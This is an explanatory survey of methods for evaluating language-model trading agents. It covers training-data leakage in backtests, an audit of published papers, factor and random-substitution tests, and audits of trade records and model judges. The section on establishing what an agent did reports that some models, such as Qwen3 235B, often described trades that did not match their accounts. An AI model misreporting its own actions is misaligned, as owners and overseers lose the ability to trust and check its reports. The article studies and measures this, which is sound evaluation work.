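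Evaluators can't correct such a ranking by subtracting estimated costs afterwards. A policy's own costs and fill rate explained less than 2% of its change in rank, so Xue recommends rerunning the whole comparison under different assumptions.

### An audit of 91 papers

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) counts how often published research has these faults. Zhang selected 91 papers from a personal collection of 233 on language models and trading. Each of the 91 described trading agents or strategy searches, or reported a headline return or Sharpe ratio. Zhang then wrote ten questions to ask about each paper. Before anyone answered them for any paper, Zhang fixed the questions, the list of papers, the analysis script and five predictions, and stored them in a version-control system that would show later changes.

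Language models coded the 91 papers. They had to support each answer with a word-for-word quotation, and a script confirmed that every quotation appeared in the paper. A second coder repeated the work on 18 papers without seeing the first answers. The two coders agreed on costs every time, and on look-ahead and the number of strategies tried in 89% of cases. Of the 91 papers, 75 contained a trading test.

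| What the paper did | Papers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Deducted no trading costs | 38 |
| Deducted a flat rate | 30 |
| Modelled costs from data | 7 |
| Did not discuss look-ahead from training | 30 |
| Acknowledged it but did not control it | 24 |
| Tested after the cutoff, tested live, or used a model trained only on earlier text | 21 |
| Did not discuss how many strategies it tried | 39 |
| Mentioned the search without a count | 6 |
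| Gave a count | 23 |
| Corrected the result for the number tried | 7 |

Only five papers deducted costs, controlled for look-ahead and gave a count. The median test lasted 12 months, and 18 of the 69 papers that stated a length used six months or less. Of the 54 papers that stated how many assets they traded, 20 used ten or fewer.

Two of the five predictions held. The median test lasted a year or less, and most papers whose test period might overlap with the training data did not control for it. Of these 51 papers, 50 (98%) had no control. That percentage is less striking than it sounds, because the 51 exclude papers known to have used the most common control, testing after the cutoff. A more informative figure is that 50 of all 75 tests, or two thirds, may have measured the model's memory.

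The other three predictions were wrong. Zhang expected fewer than 10% of papers to disclose how many strategies they had tried and fewer than 5% to correct for it, but 40% disclosed a number and 9% corrected for it. However, 13 of the 23 disclosed counts covered only repeated runs with different seeds, not strategies tried. Excluding those, 23% of papers disclosed or corrected for the search, still more than Zhang predicted.

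Zhang also expected higher Sharpe ratios in papers with shorter tests and in papers that ignored costs. Only 13 papers reported a usable ratio in their abstract or conclusion, too few to detect either pattern. The median ratio was 3.46 in papers that ignored costs and 1.62 in papers that included them, but the first figure comes from only two papers.

The audit has other limits. A personal collection may not represent the field, and the coder may have misinterpreted a genuine quotation. When a paper didn't state its model's cutoff, Zhang recorded it as unknown without looking it up, so some of the 29 tests in that group may have been clean. Zhang also had to correct the analysis script after the first run because an error had automatically set the 98% figure to 100%. Zhang builds and sells research tools for this kind of work, and stands to gain if readers distrust the existing evidence.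 Zhang released the codes, quotations and script, so anyone can check the counts.

### What a stricter test left standing

Gencay tried to close most of these gaps at once. The agent had to build each strategy from a list of approved ingredients, such as a stock's rise over the past year, and could not write its own code. None of the ingredients could use future data. Trades happened a day after the signal, and the simulation charged for commissions, the difference between buying and selling prices, the effect of large orders on the price, and borrowing stock to bet against it. The system also logged every strategy the agent tested.

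The best strategies found by GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both failed. Claude's, chosen from its own search of a hundred strategies, lost 29% in the evaluation period. Gencay also repeated a shorter version of the search five times with GPT-4.1. The five winning strategies gained between 26% and 33% over the four-year evaluation period, but none had a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.29, and the pass mark was 0.95.

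In a separate test on 39 funds covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, only two approaches had a Sharpe ratio clearly above zero from 2017 to 2025. One held a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the other held all 39 funds in equal amounts. The agent's best strategy lost 21%. Gencay tested a personal trading system on gold in the same way, and the system lost 13% while gold gained 257%.

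The approved list stops a strategy from using future prices, but it can't remove what a model learned in training, and GPT-4.1 may have read about much of the period. Gencay also chose the individual stocks from a present-day list, which introduces survivorship bias. Both faults would normally help the agent, so they make its failure more convincing. The failure still doesn't prove that the strategies were worthless, because four years is a short record and the agent could use only prices and trading volumes, not news or company accounts.

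### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test only after the training cutoff | Mistimed news, missing costs | A short test in one kind of market |
| Hide names and dates | The model may recognise the period from other clues | The agent may behave differently |
| Use a model trained only on earlier text | Mistimed news, missing costs | A much weaker model |
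| Test over a longer history | The model has probably read about most of it | More data and more model calls |
| Test live | Luck, unrealistic fills if the money is simulated | Waiting, and no chance to repeat the test |

Testing on markets after the model's cutoff is the simplest remedy, provided the stated date is right. Jia measured when models' recall of market outcomes ended. Of the seven models with an official date and a measurable limit, five stopped recalling outcomes before that date, by up to eight months, one stopped on time, and one stopped a month late. An official date is therefore usually safe, with a month or two of margin. Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish no date, but measuring recall is cheap. Jia's full set of tests cost between $19 and $30 for a mid-priced model. Jia also warns that several recent models have web search switched on by default, which can let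 an agent look up market outcomes during a backtest.

The bigger problem is that newer models leave a shorter period of market data to test on. Claude Haiku 5.5's training data runs to June 2026, so by mid-November an evaluator had only about four and a half months of market data from after its training. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from that period has a standard error of about 1.6, and the period contains no crash like the one in 2020.

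Hiding names and dates lets testers use older data again, but the model may still recognize the period. With dates and obvious clues removed, Claude Haiku 4.5 still dated about 20% of Jia's economic snapshots correctly. Removing only the date can leave most of the leak in place, as with GPT-5.4-mini, where Jia traced 57% of it to other clues in the prompt. Hiding names also changes how the agent trades. In 38 of Wang's 43 paired runs, the account moved more closely with the market when the agent was given real names. An owner who plans to use real names would therefore be relying on a test in which the agent traded more cautiously.

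A model trained only on text from before the test period can't remember what came next. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models scored close to chance on financial facts from both before and after their training cutoffs. Evaluators can use models this small to check whether a trading idea would have worked without hindsight, but not how an agent built on GPT-5.6 or Claude would have traded, because the small model replaces the one that makes the agent's decisions.

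Testing over longer histories reduces the role of luck and makes it harder to pick a flattering period. *FINSABER*, the framework used in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), re-ran published strategies over two decades and more than a hundred stocks and funds. According to Zhang, most of their reported advantage disappeared. Almost all of those years fall before the models' training cutoffs, so memory should have helped the strategies. That makes their failure informative, although a success would have been hard to interpret.

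Wang notes that DeepFund, the benchmark introduced in *Time Travel Is Cheating*, runs a live fund because a live test can't leak future information. But live tests take time. *PortBench* (2026) added a real-time test because its historical data might overlap with the models' training data, and the test covered six models over 12 trading days in July 2026. A test that short can reveal broken tools or ignored limits, but it provides almost no evidence about skill.

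Developers can also protect any kind of backtest by controlling the data that the agent receives. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires every record that the agent sees to have been available at the moment of its decision, and it enforces risk limits on the portfolio itself, not just in the instructions. The data rule keeps out later news, although it doesn't remove what the model remembers from training. An evaluator can still use remembered years to look for broken limits, excessive trading and losses that occur despite hindsight, but evidence that an agent can make money has to come from a period that the model's training data doesn't cover.

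## How can skill be told apart from exposure to the market?

Even a backtest without any leaks can make an agent look more skilled than it is, because almost anyone who holds stocks in a rising market makes money. Evaluators can subtract the returns of the market and of common styles of stock from the agent's returns and examine what remains. They can also compare the agent's results with those of random choices, or with those of the same trading habits applied to shuffled events.

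### Factor regression

Factor regression splits an agent's daily returns into parts that known exposures explain and a part that they don't. Wang, whose benchmark replays the US stock market in 2020, 2022 and 2026, uses four factors:

R − F = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + e

R is the agent's return on a given day, and F is the return on Treasury bills (short-term US government debt). Each factor is a daily return too:

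- **Market:** a fund tracking the S&P 500, minus Treasury bills.
- **Size:** small companies, minus the S&P 500 fund.
- **Growth:** the Nasdaq-100, minus the S&P 500 fund.
- **Momentum:** the third of the benchmark's stocks with the best returns between six months and one month earlier, minus the third with the worst.

The regression finds the values of b that best fit the whole period. The market exposure, b₁, is called beta, and an agent with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain or lose half as much as the market. Alpha (α) is the average daily return that the four exposures don't explain, and e is the remaining daily noise.

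An agent that kept half its money in the S&P 500 fund and half in cash throughout 2022, when the fund lost 18.6%, would have lost about 9.3%, ignoring interest. It would have beaten the market by more than nine points and looked skilled in a ranking by return. But the regression would give it a beta of 0.5, which accounts for the whole loss (0.5 × −18.6% = −9.3%), so its alpha would be zero. In Wang's 2026 period, when the fund gained 12.1%, the same agent would have trailed the fund by about six points, again with an alpha of zero.

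In an even more extreme case, from one of Wang's real runs, an agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5 made four trades in all of 2022 and had a beta of 0.01. It gained 1.4%, 20 points better than the fund, by staying almost entirely in cash.

The method fits a single beta to the whole period, even though an agent may hold 70% in stocks one month and 15% the next. If the list of factors omits a style, the method also counts the return from that style as alpha, so an agent that happens to favour it can appear skilled.

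### What Wang's agents earned

Wang tested six models in 91 runs. Each agent started with $100,000 in simulated money, made decisions after every fifth trading day, and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large US companies. The table gives average returns for the runs in which Wang hid the companies' names and the dates, with the yearly alpha in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| | 2026: rising market | 2022: falling market | 2020: crash and rebound |
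|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 (+3.5) | −3.7 (−3.0) | +0.9 (−8.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 (−1.6) | −8.4 (−8.9) | +13.7 (−9.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 (−1.2) | −5.3 (−1.0) | +16.9 (−2.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 (+1.8) | +0.4 (−0.5) | +25.4 (+3.6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 (−3.2) | +1.4 (0.0) | +7.4 (−2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 (−8.7) | −1.6 (+2.7) | +10.6 (+7.7) |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
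| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |

All six models beat the fund in 2022, but on average the agents held only 44% of their money in stocks that year. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat it in 2020 by favouring growth stocks. A simple trend-following rule made more than every agent in both 2020 and 2026, although the rule, like the agents, benefited from a list of companies that are large today.

None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and the largest t-ratio was 1.79. This is weak evidence that any individual run lacked skill, because the standard error of a typical run's alpha was 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% to reach significance. The average alpha over all runs, −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, is more informative. It suggests that any stock-picking ability the agents shared was small at most.

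To measure how much exposure mattered, Wang added up the absolute values of all the parts of each return. In the median run, the four exposures made up 78% of the total. Wang also tried adding three factors built from news, in case the agents' tendency to favor well-reported companies was a separate investment style. The fit did not improve, and still no alpha was significant.

The agents also timed the market badly, selling stocks too late in the crash and then missing much of the recovery. At the market's peak on 19 February 2020, they held 69% of their money in stocks on average. At the bottom on 23 March, they held 14%. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%.

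A single run isn't enough to rank the models either. The average gap of 5.2 percentage points between seeds is more than half the 8.7 points that separated the best and worst models of 2026. Returns still differed by 5.4 points on average when Wang repeated runs with the same model, period and seed, though small changes to the code may explain some of that.

Wang tested small to mid-size models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had only public prices and headlines, with no tools or long-term memory. The results therefore don't establish what the strongest current models can do, or what an agent could do with better information.

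### Larger models on Chinese stocks

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ten agents traded the stocks of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. The benchmark, KTD-Fin, hid names and dates from the agents and gave them prices and trading volumes but no news.

KTD-Fin avoids the problem of a single beta by repeating its regression every day across all the stocks:

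stock's return = common return + sum of (exposure × style return) + residual

The common return is what all stocks earned that day. The nine styles include momentum, volatility and how easily a stock trades, and each stock's exposures to them come from data before that day. The residual is the part of a stock's return that neither the common return nor its style exposures explain. The agent's selection alpha is the sum of these residuals, each multiplied by the agent's weight in the stock.

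Suppose a stock rises 3% on a day when the market rises 1% and the stock's style adds another 1.5%. The residual is 0.5%, so an agent with a tenth of its money in the stock earns a selection alpha of 0.05%.

| Agent (% over the period) | Average return | Selection alpha | Style | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
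| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | −38.5 | +23.6 | +38.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

Five of the ten agents beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest headline return, 85%. But only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero, and only slightly. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest return but would have done better with average stocks of the same style. Headline returns are medians over several runs, while the breakdown of returns that includes selection alpha is an average, so the two don't match.

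Every agent earned a good deal from market and style exposure, so most of the gap between the best and the worst came from how much they lost through asset selection. The four agents with the worst selection alphas also traded the most, with a yearly turnover of 73 to 101 times the account's value, compared with 14 to 44 times for the others.

Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for the selection alphas, and their test covered only one market over 27 months, so small differences, such as the one between Claude and Qwen, mean little. The test also left out news and company accounts, which a language model might read better than a conventional program. Still, greater model size did not come with selection skill in this test.

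### Replacing each choice with a random one

Unlike factor regression, a random-substitution test doesn't need a list of styles. Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and direction of the trade, and repeated this 1,000 times. If an agent bought a bank on 3 March, the test compares that purchase with buying some other bank the same day. The result is a percentile rank, which averages 50 for agents with no skill.

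Wang's agents ranked at the 54th percentile on average. Of the 91 runs, 7 ranked above the 95th percentile and 6 below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected at each end by chance. Wang then repeated the test on whole portfolios, keeping the agent's daily weights but replacing each holding with another stock. The average rank was the 48th percentile when replacements came from the same sector and the 55th when they came from any sector, so the agents may have gained a little from choosing sectors but gained nothing from choosing stocks within them.

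This comparison is needed because the stocks the agents sold beat the S&P 500 fund by almost as much as the stocks they bought. Twenty trading days after the trade, the bought stocks had beaten the fund by 1.01% on average, with a t-ratio of 2.8, and the sold stocks had beaten it by 0.94%. Both groups did well because of the survivorship bias in the benchmark's list, so the gain on the bought stocks does not by itself show skill. Over five days, the sold stocks beat the fund by 0.32%, so the agents tended to sell too early.

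A substitution test can only detect skill in the choices it varies. Wang's swaps keep the day the same, so they don't detect whether an agent is good at choosing when to buy.

### What the news and the prompt contributed

An evaluator can also test which inputs an agent relies on by removing or changing them. The five models that traded actively all favored stocks with good news, although Wang's news score was almost unrelated to the following week's returns (a rank correlation of 0.004). Wang therefore reran two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, first without headlines and then with each stock's headlines replaced by another company's.

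The agents had given news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, but removing the headlines changed their returns by −0.3 percentage points on average (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). Replacing them with another company's headlines changed returns by −2.2 points (−5.3 to +1.1). The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit from news, but the results show no sign of a large one.

The agents also reacted to bad news less than they seemed to. They sold 31.4% of the holdings that had just had a bad headline, but only 20.3% of their other holdings. When Wang hid the headlines, they still sold 31.2% of the stocks with bad news, presumably because they could see that the price had fallen.

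Headlines may have reduced risk a little. The worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without them (0.2 to 1.5), but none of the other six risk-related measures clearly changed.

Instructions had a much stronger effect than news. The 30% cash rule that GPT-5.6 Luna reliably followed also cut its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points, but neither that rule nor any other in the study improved the choice of stocks. An instruction to keep half the account in cash at all times raised the return by 24.3 points in 2022, lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, and made almost no difference over the three periods combined.

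A developer could easily mistake the effect of market exposure for a better agent. In a pilot study with three models, Wang added four risk rules to the prompt, and returns rose by 7.3 points on average. Most of the gain came from how much stock the agents held and when, and very little from which stocks they held. When Wang repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna and more seeds, the same rules changed the return by −7.5 points, with an interval from −23.1 to +6.2.

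### Trading often or choosing well

Agents that trade only around events such as earnings announcements have habits, such as usually buying, that make or lose money regardless of which events they pick. Wang (2026) found in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* that buying a stock before each of 598 earnings announcements earned 18.1 basis points per announcement after costs, nearly all of it in 2020. The agents also mostly bought, and none did better than buying before every announcement. After 409 sharp price falls on bad news, an agent built on a Gemini model bought 96% of the stocks, and no agent's picks did better than buying them all.

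The *Agent Policy-Value Audit* of Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) separates the value of such a habit from the value of choosing the right events. It compares the agent with a baseline, which is the strategy the owner would otherwise use. For each event, both take a position a, which is 1 for long, −1 for short and 0 for flat (no position). If r is the stock's return around the event, adjusted for market and style, and N is the number of events, then

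deployment value: V = (1 ÷ N) × sum of (a of the agent − a of the baseline) × r

Events on which the two agree add nothing. V measures what the owner gained by using the agent, but not why. For that, the audit counts the agent's changes to the baseline by type, such as flat to long. It then hands out the same number of each type at random among events where the baseline had taken the same position. The average result is the composition benchmark:

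composition benchmark: C = average of V over all random reassignments

selection value: S = V − C

Chen and colleagues applied this to an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B that read social media posts before earnings announcements. The baseline was a fixed rule based on a statistical forecast. The agent departed from the rule on 310 of 723 announcements by 44 US consumer companies, and in 294 of those cases it changed the position from flat to long.

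Stocks on which the rule took no position rose by 67 basis points on average. Buying 294 of them at random would therefore earn, on average, about 27 basis points per event (294 × 67 ÷ 723). The other 16 changes lower this to a composition benchmark of 25.8 basis points.

The agent's deployment value was 15.2 basis points per event, but random purchases of the same kind would have earned 25.8. Its selection value was therefore 15.2 − 25.8 = −10.6 basis points. An owner who compared the deployment value only with zero would wrongly conclude that the agent had picked good events.

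The agent ranked at the 32nd percentile of the random reassignments, well within the range of luck, so this doesn't show that it picked badly. The test is also too weak to rule out a useful amount of skill, because it has an 80% chance of detecting selection value only if that value is about 61 basis points per event. Even the gain of 15.2 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −45.2 to +69.2, and 13 of the 310 changes produced most of it. After trading costs, it became a loss of 1.2.

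To see how often an ordinary test goes wrong, Chen and colleagues used the real returns to simulate 5,000 agents that made the same mix of changes at random. The ordinary test, which checks whether the result differs from zero, found skill in 11.6% of them. The audit found it in 5.3%, close to the intended 5%. Collecting more events makes the ordinary test worse, because more data makes a nonzero result easier to detect even when it has nothing to do with skill. In the most extreme simulations, the ordinary test found skill in 88% of unskilled agents. However, the audit misses slightly more real skill. When simulated agents chose rising stocks for 60% of their purchases, it detected skill in 78% of them, compared with 85% for the ordinary test.

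The audit assumes exchangeability, meaning that an agent without skill is equally likely to make its changes on any of the eligible events. Real agents may not behave this way. Suppose an agent makes more of its changes on companies that people discuss heavily online, and those stocks happen to rise more after earnings. The audit would count this as selection, even though the agent only favors a certain kind of stock. An evaluator can reduce the problem by reassigning changes only among similar events, such as those in the same year or for the same company, but can't rule out remaining differences between them. For the agent audited here, these stricter versions gave the same result.

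It is also unclear what should count as skill. Deciding to buy often when buying is profitable may be good judgement, but the audit assigns all of that to the composition benchmark. An owner may reasonably want an agent with a high composition benchmark and no selection value. But a one-line rule that buys before every announcement could probably achieve much of the same result at lower cost, and would be far easier to check.

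### Evidence that some agents can choose

The best evidence of skill comes from a live test. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a leading American model search the web every night and score each of the roughly 1,000 companies in the Russell 1000 index. They collected the scores before the market opened, so the model could not have remembered the outcomes. From April 2025 to January 2026, a portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks, updated daily, gained about 50%, while the index gained 26%. After adjusting for six factors, Chen and Pu report an alpha of 18.4 basis points a day (t-ratio 2.46), which is well above the estimated trading costs.

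The skill was limited to the highest-scoring stocks. The 20 lowest-scoring stocks did not do measurably worse than the factors predicted, and across all stocks the scores had almost no correlation with the next day's returns.

The alpha may also be too high. Beating the index by 24 points in nine months is roughly 9 basis points a day, half the reported 18.4. The rest depends largely on the portfolio's estimated beta of about 0.3, which is surprisingly low for a portfolio that favoured stocks such as Nvidia and Broadcom. This may be because the portfolio's returns run from one market opening to the next, while the standard published factors run from close to close. If the regression used those factors unchanged, the mismatch would make it underestimate beta. With a true beta near 1, the rising market would account for roughly 7 of the 18.4 basis points.

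The draft is preliminary and covers only 158 daily returns. It also reports an alpha of 0.334% in its tables but 0.184% in its text. The outperformance is still the strongest sign so far that a model with live search can find good stocks, and a longer record would show whether it lasts.

Cai and colleagues found a more modest kind of skill. They gave several models identical analyst reports on the same candidate stocks and compared each model's portfolio with an equal split among those candidates. GPT-5 beat the equal split in 14 of 18 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 11 and GPT-4o mini in 4. If the cases were independent, 14 or more wins would happen by luck less than 2% of the time, but the cases overlap, so the evidence is weaker than that. GPT-5's advantage appeared with reports GPT-5 had written, and no model beat the equal split with reports from DeepSeek-V3.2. A model could also beat the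 equal split by favouring an investment style that was doing well.

Other kinds of AI have done better in backtests. Stanford's business school describes a model that learned from market data how 170 variables related to later stock returns. In a backtest covering 1990 to 2020, it adjusted the portfolios of human fund managers and beat 93% of them. The model was trained to predict returns, so its success suggests that the data contained useful patterns but doesn't show that a general-purpose language model can find them.

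## Can a trade be judged by its records and its stated reasons?

Tests based on returns usually need more data than an agent produces before its owner changes the model. In a process audit, the auditor examines the agent's records, such as its orders, the documents it read and the reasons it wrote down, and judges whether each trade was sound given the information available to the agent at the time. An owner can start doing this on the first day of trading.

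AStockArena, which Liu and colleagues released in November 2026, shows how such an audit works. Thirteen language models each managed a simulated account of 1 million yuan and could trade shares in ten companies listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology firms. From March to June 2026, each model decided three times a day whether to buy, sell or do nothing, and had to file a report with its reasons. All the models received the same prices, news and company announcements. Together they made 3,198 decisions.

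### Establishing what the agent did

An agent's report may be wrong about its own trade, so the auditor first has to establish what happened. Liu and colleagues keep the agent's report, the orders it sent, the system's replies to those orders, and the state of the account before and after each decision. They treat the change in the account as the actual trade:

trade = shares held afterwards − shares held before

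Testers compare the agent's report, its orders and the replies to those orders with the change in the account's holdings. If an account holds 2,000 shares of a chipmaker before a decision and 2,500 after it, the agent bought 500 shares, even if its report gives a different number.

Some models often misreport their trades. Qwen3 235B filed a valid report every time it traded, but in a quarter of those reports, its description of the trade did not match the account.

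### Eight checks

| Check | What the auditor asks | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Did the agent file a valid report? | The agent trades but files nothing |
| Description | Does the report match the account? | The report describes a purchase of 5,000 shares, but the account gained 500 |
| Orders | Do the orders match the account? | The agent ordered 800 shares and gained 500, and no rejected order explains the difference |
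| Replies | Do the system's replies match the account? | A reply confirms a sale, but the holding has not changed |
| Citations | Do the sources support what the agent cites? | The report presents a profit forecast as profit already earned |
| Key facts | Did the agent deal with the important facts? | The agent buys because revenue grew and ignores a large loss in the same document |
| Account claims | Are its statements about cash, holdings and profit right? | The report claims a profit on shares that are worth less than they cost |
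| Continuity | Does a trade make sense after the previous one in the same stock? | The agent buys a stock back but ignores the condition it had set for holding it |

Code can settle the checks on reports, descriptions, orders and replies. People judge citations, key facts, account claims and continuity.

The key-facts check is especially vulnerable to hindsight. An auditor who knows that a stock later fell can easily find a warning the agent should have noticed, which is outcome bias again. The annotators therefore listed the important facts using only documents available at the time, before they saw the agent's report, its trade or any later price. They then checked whether the report had dealt with each fact. An agent can pass without agreeing with the annotators, for example by mentioning the loss and explaining why it bought anyway.

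Two of the researchers, both trained in finance, labelled the trades separately, and two outside analysts helped to settle their disagreements. The two researchers gave the same label 95.8% of the time on average. That figure can flatter them when nearly every case gets the same label, so Liu and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

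A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was about 0.9 or higher for citations, key facts and account claims. For continuity, the two researchers agreed on 94.4% of cases, but kappa was only 0.49 because almost all cases passed and chance alone would have produced 89.1% agreement. One researcher found 15 cases partly incoherent and the other found 77, so the continuity results depend heavily on who labels the cases.

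Earlier benchmarks test some of the same things. CLQT, by Qu and Chen, diagnoses how an agent reached its trades, including whether they fit its strategy. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of six benchmarks, only their own also verifies the executed trades, the evidence and the agent's statements about its account.

### What the audit found

Liu and colleagues audited 1,070 decision points at which a model had traded, and found at least one gap at 781 of them, or 73%. Gaps include both confirmed defects and cases in which the records are too incomplete to tell whether there was a defect. Only 30 of the 781 points had no confirmed defect, so counting only confirmed defects lowers the rate to 70%.

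Most of the gaps concerned evidence. At 67% of the trading points, the agent misused a source or left out an important fact. Problems with execution and account claims were less common and varied more between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap in its account claims at 49% of its trading points, and GPT-5.2 had none.

An agent can have a low error rate because it makes few checkable claims. DeepSeek V3.1 made no wrong claims about its account, but it made a checkable one in only 12 of 51 trades (24%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 97% of its trades. An auditor should therefore report how many checkable claims an agent made along with how many were wrong.

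Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.84%, and had gaps at 68.3% of its trading points. GPT-5.2 had the lowest gap rate, 52.2%, but lost 1.43%. Holding equal amounts of all ten stocks earned 1.66%.

The difference in returns is weak evidence that Claude traded better. Over 82 trading days, an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.75, so Claude's ratio of 1.79 is only about one standard error above zero. The difference in gap rates is more reliable, at about 2.8 standard errors if the trading points are independent, but they are only partly independent and each model ran only once. An audit can show a difference between two agents sooner than a comparison of returns can, because every trade gives a result that doesn't depend on what the market did next.

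A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, made fewer clerical mistakes when Liu and colleagues later ran it on the same market data. None of its 96 trades had gaps in execution or account claims, but 41 (43%) had evidence gaps, 36 of them confirmed. If other new models follow this pattern, the checks that code can perform will find fewer and fewer problems, and reviewers will have to rely mostly on checks that need judgement.

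### Do audits find the trades that matter?

A trade with an evidence gap may still be good. To see whether the gaps were linked to losses, Liu and colleagues replayed each account without the trades that had failed a check. They kept the remaining trades at their original times and sizes, as far as the account's new cash and holdings allowed.

When Liu and colleagues replayed the trading without the 849 trades that had evidence gaps, the return of the 12 models that traded rose by 8.86 percentage points on average. They then repeated the replay 1,000 times, each time removing the same number of purchases and sales from each model but choosing them at random. Removing random trades also raised returns, so the 8.86-point gain alone is not strong support for the audit.

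| Average change after removal | Trades with evidence gaps | Random trades | Middle 95% of random results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, in percentage points | +8.86 | +5.32 | −0.08 to +11.26 |
| Sharpe ratio | +0.61 | +0.03 | −0.52 to +0.52 |
| Sortino ratio | +0.82 | −0.31 | −1.12 to +0.45 |
| Calmar ratio | +2.68 | +0.08 | −1.23 to +1.70 |

More than half of the gain in return therefore came from removing trades of any kind, and the rest could easily be due to chance. Two thirds of the removed trades were sales, so the replayed accounts probably gained by keeping stocks that later rose.

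The audit did better on measures that take risk into account. The Sortino ratio is like the Sharpe ratio but counts only downward swings, and the Calmar ratio divides the yearly return by the maximum drawdown. All three ratios improved more than they did in 97.5% of the random replays. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the Calmar result is still below the usual 5% significance threshold, at 4%.

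Averages also hide large differences between models. Removing the evidence-gap trades raised DeepSeek V3.2's return from 7.5% to 36.2% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 10.84% to 2.04%. It raised GPT-6 Sol's return from 4.85% to 38.28%, and its largest drawdown from 8.2% to 15.0%. A single stock can account for most of such a gain in return. In a replay that removed only the 36 trades with confirmed gaps, the chip designer Montage Technology contributed more than the entire gain.

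The replay can't show what would happen if an agent learned to handle evidence better, because a real agent that skipped a trade would have seen a different account the next day and might then have made different decisions. The audit also had no separate period on which to test the finding. It gives good evidence about how carefully the agents worked, but only weak evidence that careless trades did more damage than careful ones.

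### Models as judges

Two people can label 1,384 trades, but not every trade made by several thousand agents, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge.

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra the same materials as their annotators, along with a dozen worked examples. GPT-6 Pro matched the final human labels 93.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 91.6%, not far below the 95.8% agreement between the two researchers. Both models did best on key facts, at 98.4% and 96.1%, but they only had to check reports against a list of facts that people had already written, so the result doesn't show that they could decide which facts mattered. Agreement was lower on citations, at 89.0% and 86.8%, where the models had to interpret the sources themselves.

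Judges disagree much more when they have to give a score than when they answer a narrow question. In *TraderBench*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three models score the same GPT-5.2 answers from 0 to 100. Retrieval tasks required the agent to find facts in company filings and market data, analysis tasks were self-contained calculations, and options tasks covered contracts whose value depends on another asset's price. A formula scored the cryptocurrency trading from its results, without a judge.

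| Judge | Retrieval | Analysis | Options | Crypto trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.2 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.6 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 47.4 |
| Difference between highest and lowest | 28.8 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 0.3 |

The overall score varied by 11.3 points depending on the judge, from 55.2 to 66.5. Only 2.4 points separated the top three agents in the main ranking, for which GPT-5.2 judged its own answers. The options scores varied less, probably because many options answers contain numbers that a judge can check.

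Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMACE*, divide the work accordingly. They ran five models for 30 days with simulated money, trading cryptocurrencies and US stocks every four hours. In one version, each agent received a set of hard rules, such as a cap on how much it could hold in a single asset, and some softer preferences. Code checked the trades:

rule score = share of rounds that kept every hard rule × average share of preferences met

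A model judge then scored the agent's explanation out of 10 for identifying the rules that applied and out of 10 for handling conflicts between them. The explanation score is the sum divided by 20.

Zhao and colleagues had three models judge the same explanations. The judges' rankings had an average correlation of 0.83, and all three put Qwen3-Max last. Individual scores were less stable. In another version of the test, the judges rated how well Gemini 3.1 Pro used its stored notes, and gave it 0.34, 0.49 and 0.67 for the same records. An owner can therefore compare two agents fairly safely by using the same judge for both, but a pass mark of, say, 0.6 won't necessarily mean the same thing with a different judge.

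The evaluation can also fail before the judge reads anything. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) first check that the task, the reference answer and the agent's record are complete and belong together, and withhold a score otherwise. Two models then judge independently, and experts settle large disagreements. In a test of three research agents on 62 tasks, expert review lowered the overall score of all three. Tian and colleagues work for a financial-data vendor, and their agents wrote reports rather than trading, but the precaution applies to trading too. AStockArena counts both missing reports and news articles missing from the archive as gaps, so it can blame an agent for the evaluator's incomplete archive as well as for the agent's own failure to produce a report.

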